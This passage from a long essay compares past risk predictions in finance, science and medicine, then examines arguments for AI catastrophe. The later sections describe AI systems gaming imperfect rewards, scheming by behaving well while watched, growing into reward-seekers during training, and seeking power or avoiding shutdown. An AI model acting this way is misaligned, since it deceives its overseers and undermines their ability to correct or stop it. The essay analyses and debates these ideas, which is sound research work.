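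A risk limit that makes one bank safer can endanger a group of banks that all follow it. If daily price swings double, the bank in the example has a value at risk of about $46 million and must sell half its shares to get back to a limit of $23 million. If 20 similar banks do the same, they all try to sell a total of $10 billion of shares at once. The sales push prices down further, which raises the measured risk again and forces the banks to sell more.

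Forced sales did spread losses in 2007. That June the bank Merrill Lynch seized $850 million of CDOs from two failing funds but could sell them for only about 20% of their face value. The low price led investors around the world to mark down similar holdings. In August several hedge funds with similar strategies sold the same shares, and Goldman Sachs's finance chief described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". On a bell curve, even a fall of eight standard deviations should happen about once in six trillion years, so these moves showed that the model was wrong.

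Neither episode is a clean test of Danielsson's argument. Merrill was a lender seizing collateral, not a bank obeying a risk limit, and most American commercial banks were still under the older rules when the crisis began. His group was more clearly right to warn, in the same paper, that risk models underestimated how often different investments would fall together and that credit ratings were too unreliable to build regulation on.

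### Rajan's warning about hidden risks

In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, spoke at a conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, that honored Alan Greenspan, the retiring head of the US central bank. Rajan argued that the way investment managers were paid encouraged them to take *tail risks*, which have a small chance of causing very large losses.

Suppose a manager earns $1 million a year by insuring someone against a $100 million loss that has a 2% chance of happening each year. This is a bad deal, because the expected cost is $2 million a year. But there is a 90% chance that five years will pass without a loss, during which the manager looks skilled and collects bonuses. Competitors who avoid the risk earn less and come under pressure to take it too. Rajan also pointed out that banks kept some of the risks they created, and that if they doubted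 one another's health, they might stop lending to each other.

The audience was mostly hostile. Former US Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers called the paper's premise "slightly Luddite" and compared financial innovation to advances in transport, which make people better off despite occasional accidents. Donald Kohn, a Federal Reserve governor, argued that new financial products made the system more resilient by spreading risk. They had some evidence, because the big banks had come through the stock market crash of 2000 to 2002 without a major failure. The economist Alan Blinder partly defended Rajan, particularly on pay.

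Banks did become reluctant to lend to each other in August 2007, and paying bonuses at once on ten-year deals fits Rajan's account of incentives. However, Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz reported in 2011 that banks whose chief executives had more of their own wealth at stake did no better in the crisis. Bad incentives may therefore explain traders' behavior better than that of bank executives, some of whom seem to have believed that what they owned was safe. Rajan was right about several mechanisms but did not forecast this particular crisis. He had described a catastrophe as unlikely, given no date and not singled out subprime mortgages.

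### Minsky and the danger of calm

The American economist Hyman Minsky, who died in 1996, argued that stability makes a financial system fragile. He divided borrowers into three groups. *Hedge* borrowers can pay the interest and repay the loan from their income. *Speculative* borrowers can pay the interest but must keep taking new loans to repay the old ones. *Ponzi* borrowers can't even pay the interest, and depend on their property rising in value. During a long calm, people who borrow more earn more, and lenders who refuse risky customers lose business. More borrowers therefore move into the second and third groups, until a pause in rising prices is enough to ruin many of them.

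According to Naked Capitalism's *Anticipating Financial Instability* (2009), most central bankers before the 2008 crisis thought that steady inflation would also keep the financial system stable.

Subprime lending fits Minsky's description well. Many of the loans had a low interest rate for two years and then a much higher one, so borrowers counted on refinancing, which required house prices to keep rising. Lenders also became less cautious. Specialist investors had once studied the underlying mortgages closely before buying BBB securities, but by 2006 CDOs were buying about 90% of subprime BBB securities. MacKenzie describes CDO managers who complained about the quality but bought anyway, because they earned their fees only if they filled the pool. He considers it plausible but unproven that the loss of those careful buyers led to worse lending.

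Minsky's theory doesn't specify how long a calm period has to last before it becomes dangerous, so someone who followed it could have expected a crisis in 1995 as easily as in 2007.

### Who saw it coming?

Dirk Bezemer, an economist at the University of Groningen, searched for people who had predicted the crisis. In *No One Saw This Coming* (Bezemer, 2009), he accepted only forecasters who had explained their reasoning, linked a fall in property prices to a recession, published the prediction themselves and given some idea of when it would happen. He found twelve, including Robert Shiller, Nouriel Roubini and Wynne Godley, but the timing requirement excludes Rajan.

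Bezemer argues that models based on accounting helped people anticipate the crisis, while standard economic models did not. Accounting models track who owes what to whom. Every dollar that households spend beyond their income adds to their debts or reduces their savings, and when they can't borrow any more, their spending has to fall. Godley worked with such a model at the Levy Economics Institute in New York State. In April 2007 the institute forecast that growth would slow "almost to zero sometime between now and 2008", according to its *Why some economists could see the crisis coming*. The American economy did stop growing in 2008, but the institute had forecast a slowdown, not the banking panic and the fall in output of about 4% that followed.

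One objection is that some forecasters always predict disaster. American recessions began in 1990, 2001 and 2007, so someone who predicted one every year from 1983 to 2007 would have been wrong 22 times out of 25, but the 2007 prediction could still have met all of Bezemer's criteria. He started with people who had been right, so his list can't show how often they, or others using the same methods, were wrong.

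Other forecasts by people on the list had mixed results. The Australian economist Steve Keen used the same reasoning about household debt to predict that Australian house prices would fall by 40%, but they soon rose. The investment adviser Peter Schiff expected the dollar to collapse and recommended foreign shares, but in the crisis the dollar rose and foreign shares fell even more than American ones. Fred Harrison, a British writer, said in 2005 that property prices would turn at the end of 2007 or in early 2008, which was accurate for Britain. He relied on an 18-year cycle in land prices, but there have been too few such cycles to test the idea properly.

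### The more mathematical side was wrong

The reassuring models were much more mathematical than the warnings of Minsky and Rajan. A bank could use an estimated default rate of 0.008% to set a price or justify a bonus, but it could do little with an argument that calm periods encourage recklessness. Yet the precision of that estimate came from the formula, whose inputs were partly guesses.

Mathematics could also have supported the warnings. In 1999 Paul Embrechts, a mathematician in Danielsson's group, had published a paper with two colleagues on how correlation can mislead people about extreme losses. In about 2006 some CDO specialists at a rating agency, out of curiosity, applied Vasicek's formula to the mortgages behind the securities and found a correlation of about 0.8 between BBB securities. In the earlier example, replacing 0.3 with 0.8 makes the senior tranche 13 times as likely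 to lose money. But the specialists thought their method was crude, and rating these CDOs was not their job at the time, so they never wrote up the result.

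## What the reliable predictions had in common

Most of the nine cases contain both good and bad predictions, so the table rates one claim from each case by what people knew when they made it. "Independent checking" means people working separately had reached the same result.

| Claim | Measured inputs | Tested mechanism | Extrapolation distance | Bounding assumptions | Partial tests | Independent checking | Outcome |
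|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain reaction: the Chicago pile, 1942 | Yes | Yes | Short | No | Yes | Partly | Right |
| Atmospheric ignition: the safety argument, 1946 | Partly | Partly | Medium | Yes | Partly | Partly | Right |
| Ozone: the CFC warning, 1974 | Yes | Partly | Medium | No | No | Partly | Right about the danger, missed the polar loss |
| Carbon dioxide: the warming estimate, 1979 | Yes | Yes | Medium | Partly | Partly | Yes | Right so far |
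| Resistance: insects and Bt crops, 1996 | Partly | Yes | Short | No | Yes | Yes | Right, but timing varied |
| Computer attacks: SHA-1, 2005 | Yes | Yes | Short | No | Yes | Yes | Right |
| First-time engineering: the first shuttle flight, 1981 | Yes | Partly | Medium | Yes | Yes | Partly | Safe, with two large errors |
| Technology alarms: smoke from Kuwait, 1991 | Partly | Partly | Long | No | No | No | Wrong about global effects |
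| Finance: AAA ratings of mortgage CDOs, 2006 | Partly | No | Long | No | No | No | Wrong |

The two failed predictions differ from the others most clearly in how far they extrapolated. Carl Sagan compared oil fires with a volcano that had thrown debris into the stratosphere. The rating agencies applied default rates from a housing boom to loans that would go bad together once prices fell. Fermi's final pile was bigger than his test piles, but it used the same materials, and he measured it as it grew.

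The failures also lacked independent support. Other groups expected the Kuwait smoke to stay much lower than Sagan feared. Moody's and Standard & Poor's used similar correlations, but neither had good data, so their agreement was weak evidence that either was right.

A measurement is a reliable basis for prediction only while the conditions that produced it still hold. The agencies used measured inputs but still went wrong, because the measurements came from boom years. Monsanto based its reassurance about glyphosate on long field experience, but that experience came from a different pattern of use.

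Some conclusions held even with very inaccurate inputs. Frisch and Peierls underestimated the critical mass 77-fold and were still right that a bomb was possible. The AAA ratings, however, depended on accurate inputs. In the earlier example of a large pool of loans, raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.3 made a loss on the senior tranche more than 3,000 times as likely. One useful test of a prediction is therefore how wrong its inputs would have to be to change its conclusion.

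A bounding calculation answers that question, though most of the successful predictions did not include a full one. Its assumptions should also work against its conclusion. Someone arguing that an activity is safe should assume the most dangerous plausible values, and someone arguing that it will do harm should assume the least dangerous ones. A warning based on worst-case values shows only that harm is possible. Charney's panel came close to the right method for a warning when it looked for an effect that could make global warming negligible and found none.

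Most of the successful predictions were more accurate about what the danger was than about its size or date. Molina and Rowland at first expected faster ozone loss than scientists later measured, partly because they used some inaccurate reaction rates from the literature, as Schummer explains. Over Antarctica, however, the loss was far greater than any model had predicted. Fermi was able to predict much more precisely the layer at which his pile would become critical, because he could measure how close it was getting.

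### Why mathematics is not enough

Mathematical form did not make predictions reliable, because a formula is only as good as its inputs. The rating agencies used formulas and did worse than Raghuram Rajan, who warned of hidden financial risks mostly in words. Drexler's arithmetic about self-copying machines had the same weakness as the agencies' formulas.

The ratings failed partly because banks picked securities to exploit them, a problem that doesn't arise with nitrogen nuclei, which don't react to calculations about them. But nobody was exploiting Moisseiff's calculations for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, and the bridge still failed because he had left out the effect that destroyed it.

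Mathematics still helps, because people have to state their assumptions and others can then change them. The specialists at a rating agency did this when they recalculated the correlation between mortgage securities. Nobody could check Minsky's claim about calm periods this way.

### The chance that the calculation is wrong

A calculation can also contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when a report calculates the probability of a catastrophe, its figure holds only if its argument is sound. The full probability is

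P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound, and P(X | A) is the chance of X if A is true.

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report has a serious flaw, in which case the chance of catastrophe is one in a hundred. The case where the report is sound adds just under one in a million to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 1/100 × 1/1,000, or ten in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, most of it from the possible flaw. If the report's own figure were a thousand times smaller, the total would fall only to about ten in a million.

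The result depends heavily on how likely the catastrophe would be if the report were flawed:

| Chance of catastrophe if the report is flawed | Total chance | Share due to a possible flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 101 in a million | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 11 in a million | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in a million | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 in a million | 9% |

One in a thousand is a reasonable guess for the chance of a flaw, and it may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. They also count about 30 steps in the argument by Dar's group that the RHIC collider was safe. A one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one. The group's limit on the risk was two in a billion per year. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific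 Research* (2017) describes a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A figure that small is almost worthless as an estimate of the risk, because the chance of a mistake in the argument is so much larger.

Bounding calculations don't remove this problem, because they protect against wrong inputs but not against errors in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. No cautious choice of inputs could have corrected for radioactivity, which nobody had discovered. If Bates and Chadwick are right, Ord and colleagues themselves made a mistake when they attributed the size of the Castle Bravo explosion to lithium-7.

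The chance of catastrophe if the safety argument fails is the hardest number to estimate. Ord and colleagues thought it would be too bold to put this chance below 0.15% for the Large Hadron Collider without a substantial argument. But a bad argument for safety is not evidence of danger. For example, in 2005, five years after RHIC started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom showed that the case for its safety left out the fact that nobody would survive to observe a disaster. After correcting for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

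The best protection against a flawed argument is to have other arguments that don't depend on it. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, both will fail only one time in a million. The main study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider argued first that any black holes should evaporate. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have shown whether they were dangerous. If they could also lose their charge, the survival of dense stars ruled out any that could destroy the earth quickly.

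Some critics object that this reasoning would forbid everything, because nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. The formula also counts against overconfident warnings. Paul Ehrlich wrote that nothing could prevent hundreds of millions of deaths from famine, but even a one-in-five chance that he had misjudged future harvests should have kept his confidence below 100%.

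### How often plausible mechanisms mislead in medicine

Doctors can test many plausible mechanisms in controlled trials, so they have a much better record of which ones failed than people who study disasters do. A well-known example is the use of drugs to suppress extra heartbeats after a heart attack. Patients who have many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, and doctors widely prescribed the drugs. But nobody knew whether they prevented deaths, according to *Preliminary report* (1989), which gave the first results of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST).

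CAST enrolled patients whose extra heartbeats the drugs could suppress and randomly gave them either a drug or a placebo. Journal Watch reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on two of the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Abnormal heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Doctors were right that extra beats were a sign of danger and that the drugs suppressed them, but they had not tested whether suppressing the beats would save lives.

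The philosopher Bennett Holman puts more of the blame on drug companies. Leefmann (2021) recounts in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* that experts had disagreed about the theory all along, and that even one of its leading supporters thought only a minority of patients needed treatment. Companies supported the chairman of a conference that accepted a reduction in extra heartbeats as sufficient evidence that a drug worked, and then promoted favorable studies. If Holman is right, the case also shows weak independent checking. But the companies' campaign worked partly because the mechanism sounded convincing.

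Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, would trust reasoning from a mechanism on two conditions:

- Researchers have identified the mechanisms that link the treatment to the outcome, and know how they behave when someone intervenes.
- The reasoning allows for the complexity of those mechanisms and for the fact that they produce their effects only some of the time.

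His example is a large goiter, a swelling of the thyroid gland that can press on the windpipe. Doctors had good evidence that radiotherapy shrinks goiters and is generally safe, so they could infer that it would help these patients breathe. A later trial confirmed that it did. The CFC warning came close to meeting the first condition in the upper stratosphere, where chemists had measured the main reactions, but not over the poles, where they knew too little about reactions on particles.

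A mechanism that works in one place can also fail in another. *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013) describes a nutrition program in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that cut severe malnutrition among young children by at least a third. A similar program in Bangladesh achieved little. Children's bodies presumably used the food in the same way, but many Bangladeshi families gave it to other relatives. The program also taught mothers about nutrition, but men did the shopping and mothers-in-law often ran the household. The philosopher Daniel Steel recommends comparing the steps most likely to differ between the two places, which is easier than studying the whole mechanism again.

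Drug development gives a rough idea of how often plausible mechanisms fail. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues found in *Need for NAMs* (2026) that about 91% of the drugs that entered human trials in the 2010s never reached the market, about the same as in the 1960s. On average, 77% of failures had biological causes, such as the drug being ineffective or unsafe. Several members of the team belong to groups that promote alternatives to animal testing, which gives them a reason to emphasize failure. But Minikel, Painter and colleagues, who study genetics, also give an approval rate of about 10% in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (2024).

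Minikel and colleagues found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetic evidence linked their target to the disease. If a drug without such evidence has a 9% chance of success, one with it has about a 23% chance. Empirical evidence therefore helps a great deal, but most of the drug ideas it supports still fail.

Treatments already in use have a better record. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found that in 396 trials, 24% of those that tested an established practice, the practice was no better than an older or lesser one. The share among all practices may be lower, because researchers have more reason to test the ones they doubt. Some practices also never depended on a theory about mechanisms.

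These rates do not apply directly to warnings, because damaging something, as a hazard does, is usually easier than improving how a body works, as a drug must. But the fear that bacteria with recombinant DNA would spread cancer proved wrong in much the same way as the reasoning behind the heart drugs, at steps nobody had tested.

### Two attempts to study warnings systematically

In its 2020 survey, AI Impacts looked for people who had worked on a severe and complex problem decades in advance, without help from most scientists, experience of similar problems, or feedback on their efforts. One researcher spent about half an hour on each of 20 leads and scored them from 0 to 10 on seven criteria. The combined score gave the most weight to acting early and working without feedback. The average was 5.6. None of the leads was clearly as prescient as Szilard's work on the chain reaction, which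 scored 7.24.

Feedback was usually available, even in cases that at first seemed to lack it. Switzerland, for example, could prepare its mountain defenses by watching which weapons and tactics worked in other countries' wars. AI Impacts left open whether people preparing for advanced AI will have the same advantage.

A high score does not mean a warning was right. Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* scored 5.99, while the year-2000 computer problem, which was real, scored 5.76. Preparations for a religious apocalypse scored 4.88. Clair Patterson, a geochemist who correctly warned about lead in gasoline, scored only 3.74 because the harm had already begun. The scores are also very uncertain. In more than half the cases, the top of the plausible range was above Szilard's score.

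*Warnings* (2017), by former White House officials Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, examines disasters that someone had foreseen, including Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident and Bernard Madoff's fraud. The people who had been right tended to be proven experts who argued from data, questioned accepted views and felt personally responsible for raising the alarm. They were often anxious and sometimes hard to like. Clarke and Eddy also considered the warnings, the officials who received them and the critics who rejected them. They noticed that officials tend to dismiss warnings of disasters that have never happened before.

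These criteria may help an official decide whom to listen to, but Clarke and Eddy developed them from warnings that had come true, and mistaken warners can meet them too. Sagan and Turco were experts who used data and spoke out, but their warning about the Kuwait fires was mistaken. Molina and Rowland had little experience with the atmosphere when they correctly warned about CFCs.

### Limits of the comparison

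Nine cases are too few to establish a rule. If each of the six features in the first table were missing from two cases chosen at random, there would be a 16% chance that at least one feature would be missing from exactly the two failures. Extrapolation distance and independent checking both separate the failures from the other cases in this way. Two such matches would be much less likely by chance if the ratings were independent and the raters didn't know the outcomes. But the features overlap, and anyone rating these cases today knows how they ended.

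Even Bethe and Teller described the extrapolation for atmospheric ignition differently. If that case were rated "long" instead of "medium", extrapolation distance would no longer separate the successes from the failures.

The cases are also famous, and less famous warnings might not fit the pattern. Schummer mentions that before anyone suspected CFCs, scientists worried that water vapor from supersonic aircraft would form hydroxyl in the stratosphere and destroy ozone. Laboratory experiments supported the mechanism, as they did for chlorine, but the aircraft would have added very little to the hydroxyl that forms naturally. A fairer test would rate warnings before anyone knows the outcome.

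## The theory behind AI catastrophe arguments

The main argument that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe has four steps: AI systems become far more capable than people, they pursue goals their developers did not intend, they gain power and keep it, and people can no longer correct them.

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided a similar argument into six claims about the world by 2070. He gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier claims were true. A critique by the philosopher David Thorstad, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), restates the claims, which are listed here with Carlsmith's figures:

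- Building powerful AI agents will be possible and affordable (65%).
- People will have strong incentives to build them (80%).
- Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use (40%).
- Some misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways (65%).
- The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power (40%).
- This will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

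Multiplying the figures gives about 5%, which Carlsmith later raised to more than 10%. The result depends heavily on the third, fourth and fifth claims, whose probabilities he had to estimate mostly from theory. Raising each of those three to 80% would increase the result to 25%.

### AI that improves AI

AI could become far more capable because companies keep spending more on computers and researchers. Progress could be faster if AI systems do the research themselves, since each improvement would then produce better researchers. The British mathematician I. J. Good described this possibility in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion".

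Better researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because the easy discoveries come first. A simple model compares the two effects. Suppose that AI does all the research and that doubling the quality of AI software doubles the amount of research it can do. Let r be the number of times software quality doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of quality then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but twice as much research gets done each month. So

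time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last and growth accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows down. The threshold works like k = 1 in a nuclear chain reaction. If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones take this long:

| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 34 months | 64 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
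| 1.2 | 11 months | 8 months |
| 3.6 | 7 months | 7 weeks |

In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought considered values of r from 0.4 to 3.6 plausible, with a middle estimate of 1.2. They relied on records of how quickly software had improved as more people worked on it. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, which would mean slowing progress, but got higher values in some other fields. So these estimates don't settle whether growth would accelerate. Even if r starts above 1, it must eventually fall as software approaches whatever limits exist.

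The model also leaves out computing power. AI researchers have to run experiments, and if the number of computers stays the same, a million extra researchers may spend most of their time waiting to run them. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to estimate how easily research labor can replace computing power. Their main analysis found that it could do so easily. When they accounted for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced models, they found that labor could hardly replace computing power at all, in which case extra AI researchers would add little. People in the industry still disagreed in September 2026, and Patel (2026) put the question to three of them in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*.

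### Optimizing an imperfect measure

A highly capable AI system is dangerous only if it uses its capability for something people don't want. The way developers train AI is one reason to expect that it might. In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries different actions, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. Developers can't write down everything they care about, so the score measures it imperfectly. Thorstad describes an agent that lost points for every dry tomato plant it could see, so it put a bucket over its head.

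A mistake in the score does more damage the harder a system searches for high scores. Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso proved a result about this in 2024. They treated the score as the true value of an output plus an error, and supposed that developers penalize a model for moving too far from the way it behaved before. The result depends on how common very large errors are:

- If very large errors are extremely rare and errors are unrelated to true value, then relaxing the penalty lets true value rise without limit.
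- If very large errors are more common (a *heavy-tailed* distribution), a model can earn an arbitrarily high score while its outputs are no better than before.

For example, suppose that true value and error both follow bell curves centered on zero, each with a standard deviation of 1. Outputs that score 10 have an average true value of 5, so choosing high-scoring outputs works, though less well than the scores suggest. Now suppose that one output in a million contains a trick that adds 10 to its score. Among outputs scoring at least 10, those with the trick outnumber the others by about 650,000 to one, and their average true value is about 0.6.

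The same researchers measured the errors of some existing reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers. The errors were consistent with the safer case, but the researchers warned that future sources of reward might be different. Their theorem also doesn't imply a catastrophe, because outputs that are "no better than before" may be useless without being harmful.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, imagined a worse result, in which an AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumors so that it can run more trials. Thorstad objects that this scenario fits a machine with one hard-coded instruction, not a language model, which has learned a great deal about morality. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would use the method in Russell's example, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

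Thorstad is right that an advanced AI would understand what Russell's instruction meant. But his test shows only how one chatbot answered his question. An AI can know what people want and still act on whatever its training rewarded, just as a student can know the purpose of an exam and still cheat.

### The counting argument

Even a perfect score during training would not guarantee that an AI had learned the intended goal, because different goals can lead to the same behavior. Thorstad mentions an agent trained to open chests with keys. Nothing in its training separated that goal from collecting keys, and it came to value collecting keys too. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

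Some people worry about a more dangerous version of this, called *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well in training so that it will be released and can pursue some other goal later. In 2023, Carlsmith discussed a *counting argument* for scheming. An AI with almost any long-term goal would have a reason to behave well while developers were watching, but few goals are the ones the developers intended. If schemers' goals greatly outnumber the other goals that fit the training, training seems more likely to produce a schemer. The essay *counting arguments in ai safety* notes that all such reasoning depends on having no strong reason to expect training to favor the rarer kind of goal.

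Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the counting argument would also show that neural networks can't learn. Suppose a network has to learn a rule that gives a yes or no output based on the answers to ten yes-or-no questions. There are 1,024 possible sets of answers, and the network sees the right output for 1,000 of them. About 17 million rules fit those 1,000 cases, and only one is right about all of the other 24. A rule drawn at random from the 17 million would get about half of those 24 wrong. Yet networks usually do far better than that on new examples, because training strongly favors some rules over others. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares the counting argument to the creationist claim that working proteins are too rare to have evolved, which ignores natural selection.

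This is a strong objection to counting goals as if training picked them at random. Carlsmith had put more weight on a looser version of the argument, in which the large number of possible schemers is a reason to take scheming seriously but doesn't give an exact probability. He estimated a roughly 25% chance of scheming for advanced AI trained by the usual methods, far below what a literal count would imply.

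Defenders of the counting argument also reply that networks generalize well partly because engineers spent years finding methods that make them do so, and that nobody has had the same practice at preventing scheming. They add that engineers can catch a network that has learned the wrong rule by testing it on new examples, but a schemer would pass such a test on purpose.

There is some evidence that small changes to training can separate goals that had looked the same. In a 2022 study, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on video-game levels where a coin always lay at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made this much less common. But the researchers knew which two goals to separate, and developers may not know this for a more capable system.

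The counting argument shows that good behavior in training leaves an AI's goal uncertain, but the likelihood of a bad goal depends on which goals training favors.

### Which traits spread in training

Researchers have begun to study that question directly. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization known for testing models for scheming, said in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) that such tests had become its second priority because they can't show what the next generation of models will do. It now studies how training shapes behavior.

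Much of this work treats training as a kind of natural selection. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) recommends describing a model as a collection of patterns, meaning computations that influence what the model does. Training strengthens the patterns that lead to reward and weakens the others. A pattern that leads to reward in one situation may also operate in others, even if no one intended it to.

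On December 3, 2026, Teun van der Weij and six colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which introduces a mathematical framework for how training changes a model's traits, called Trait Selection Decomposition. A trait can be anything a model does some of the time, such as trying to please its grader. The framework breaks down the change in how often a trait appears into separate training pressures, so researchers can measure which is responsible. One prediction is that, for a given amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, including seeking reward for its own sake.

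A simplified example shows why the variety of training tasks could matter. Suppose a model can earn reward on each task through a habit that works only there, or through reward-seeking (working out what the grader rewards), which works everywhere. Each habit starts out 100,000 times as strong as reward-seeking, and both grow by 1% each time training reinforces them. If there is only one task, training reinforces both equally and the habit keeps its lead. If 2,000 rounds of training are spread evenly over 100 tasks, each habit is reinforced in only 20 rounds and grows by 22%. Reward-seeking is reinforced in all 2,000 and grows about 440 million-fold, making it about 3,600 times as strong as any habit.

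In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety can also make reward-seeking dominate, however rare it is at the start. But my example assumes that every round reinforces reward-seeking, which is unrealistic because training can only strengthen what a model actually does.

Reinforcement learning may never strengthen a pattern that almost never appears. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates this "rich-get-richer" effect, in which a model's tendencies before reinforcement learning strongly influence which ones dominate afterward. If this effect holds, developers could make reward-seeking less likely by changing the earlier stages of training.

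Van der Weij and colleagues checked their framework on several training pipelines and models. Those checks support using it to measure why a trait spreads, but they don't show which traits will spread in a future system.

Evidence on whether reinforcement learning makes models seek reward is mixed. In July 2026 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported a test on versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another, and later versions sided more often with the grader. In December *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat this with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. The two models were trained differently, so the second result doesn't refute the first, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seekers.

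### Why many goals lead to power

The theory of *instrumental convergence* gives a reason to think that an AI with an unintended goal could be harmful even if the goal were modest. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and resist changes to their goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012. For example, a machine that designs bridges and one that plays chess would both do better with more computing power, and neither can do its job when switched off.

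Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, turned part of this idea into a theorem. A small decision tree shows how it works. An AI has two choices:

- Shut down, which leads to outcome A.
- Stay on, and later choose outcome B, C or D.

Suppose an AI can reach three outcomes by staying on and one by shutting down, and its goal ranks the four at random. Each outcome is equally likely to come first, so staying on leads to the top-ranked outcome in 18 of the 24 possible rankings, and shutting down does in the other 6. If staying on could lead to 99 outcomes instead of three, it would be the better choice for 99% of random goals.

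Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over possible goals:

power = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of (best achievable total − reward now)

γ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values the next step compared with the present one. The first factor keeps the total from growing without limit when the agent cares about the distant future. If each outcome lasts forever and has a random value between 0 and 1, the shutdown position has a power of 0.5, the average value of A, and staying on has a power of 0.75, the average value of the best of three outcomes.

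The theorem doesn't require every goal to be equally likely. If a goal favors shutting down, swapping the value of A with that of B, C or D produces a goal that favors staying on. At least as many rearrangements of a goal therefore favor the larger set of options as favor the smaller one. The theorem assumes that the agent always acts in the best way for its goal, and that the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the first assumption and extends the result to any decision-making method that people could redirect toward different outcomes by changing its settings.

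### Do the theorems apply to trained systems?

Developers don't choose an AI's goals by shuffling values among outcomes. Thorstad illustrates this objection with a man who could help an old lady across the street or rob her. If the values he places on the two were swapped, he would rob her, but that doesn't mean he could easily have been a robber, because the values he got from his upbringing weren't random. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would create many more rearrangements of his values that would lead him to do harm, but it wouldn't make him any more dangerous.

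Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how someone divides the outcomes. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which an AI only counts sheep. In the tree above, splitting A into ten such states would make 10 of the 13 outcomes harmless, and most random goals would then favor giving up control. A sensible agent would probably regard the ten states as much the same. If so, the number of states is no guide to what the agent will do, in Dreamland or in any other case.

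Turner later had similar doubts. In 2022 he argued that a trained system does not necessarily aim for reward, because reward only strengthens the computations that led to it. A theorem about agents that perfectly maximize a reward may therefore reveal little about the systems that training produces. In 2024 he wrote that research on AI alignment rested partly on confused ideas, and worried that people in Washington were basing policy proposals on unsound arguments.

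In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár of Google DeepMind tried to answer the objection about random goals. They considered only goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training, and proved that an agent with such a goal would still be likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. In their model, training can determine how an agent values the outcomes it encountered, but not how it values other outcomes. Their result is an improvement, but they still had to assume that the agent's goal was a more or less random choice from those that fit, which is the assumption Belrose and Pope reject.

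The informal argument is that many goals that require doing something in the world are easier to achieve with more resources. This is true however outcomes are counted, but it shows only that power would be useful. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. He concludes that the argument needs a much stronger premise, that many AI systems would want power badly enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it.

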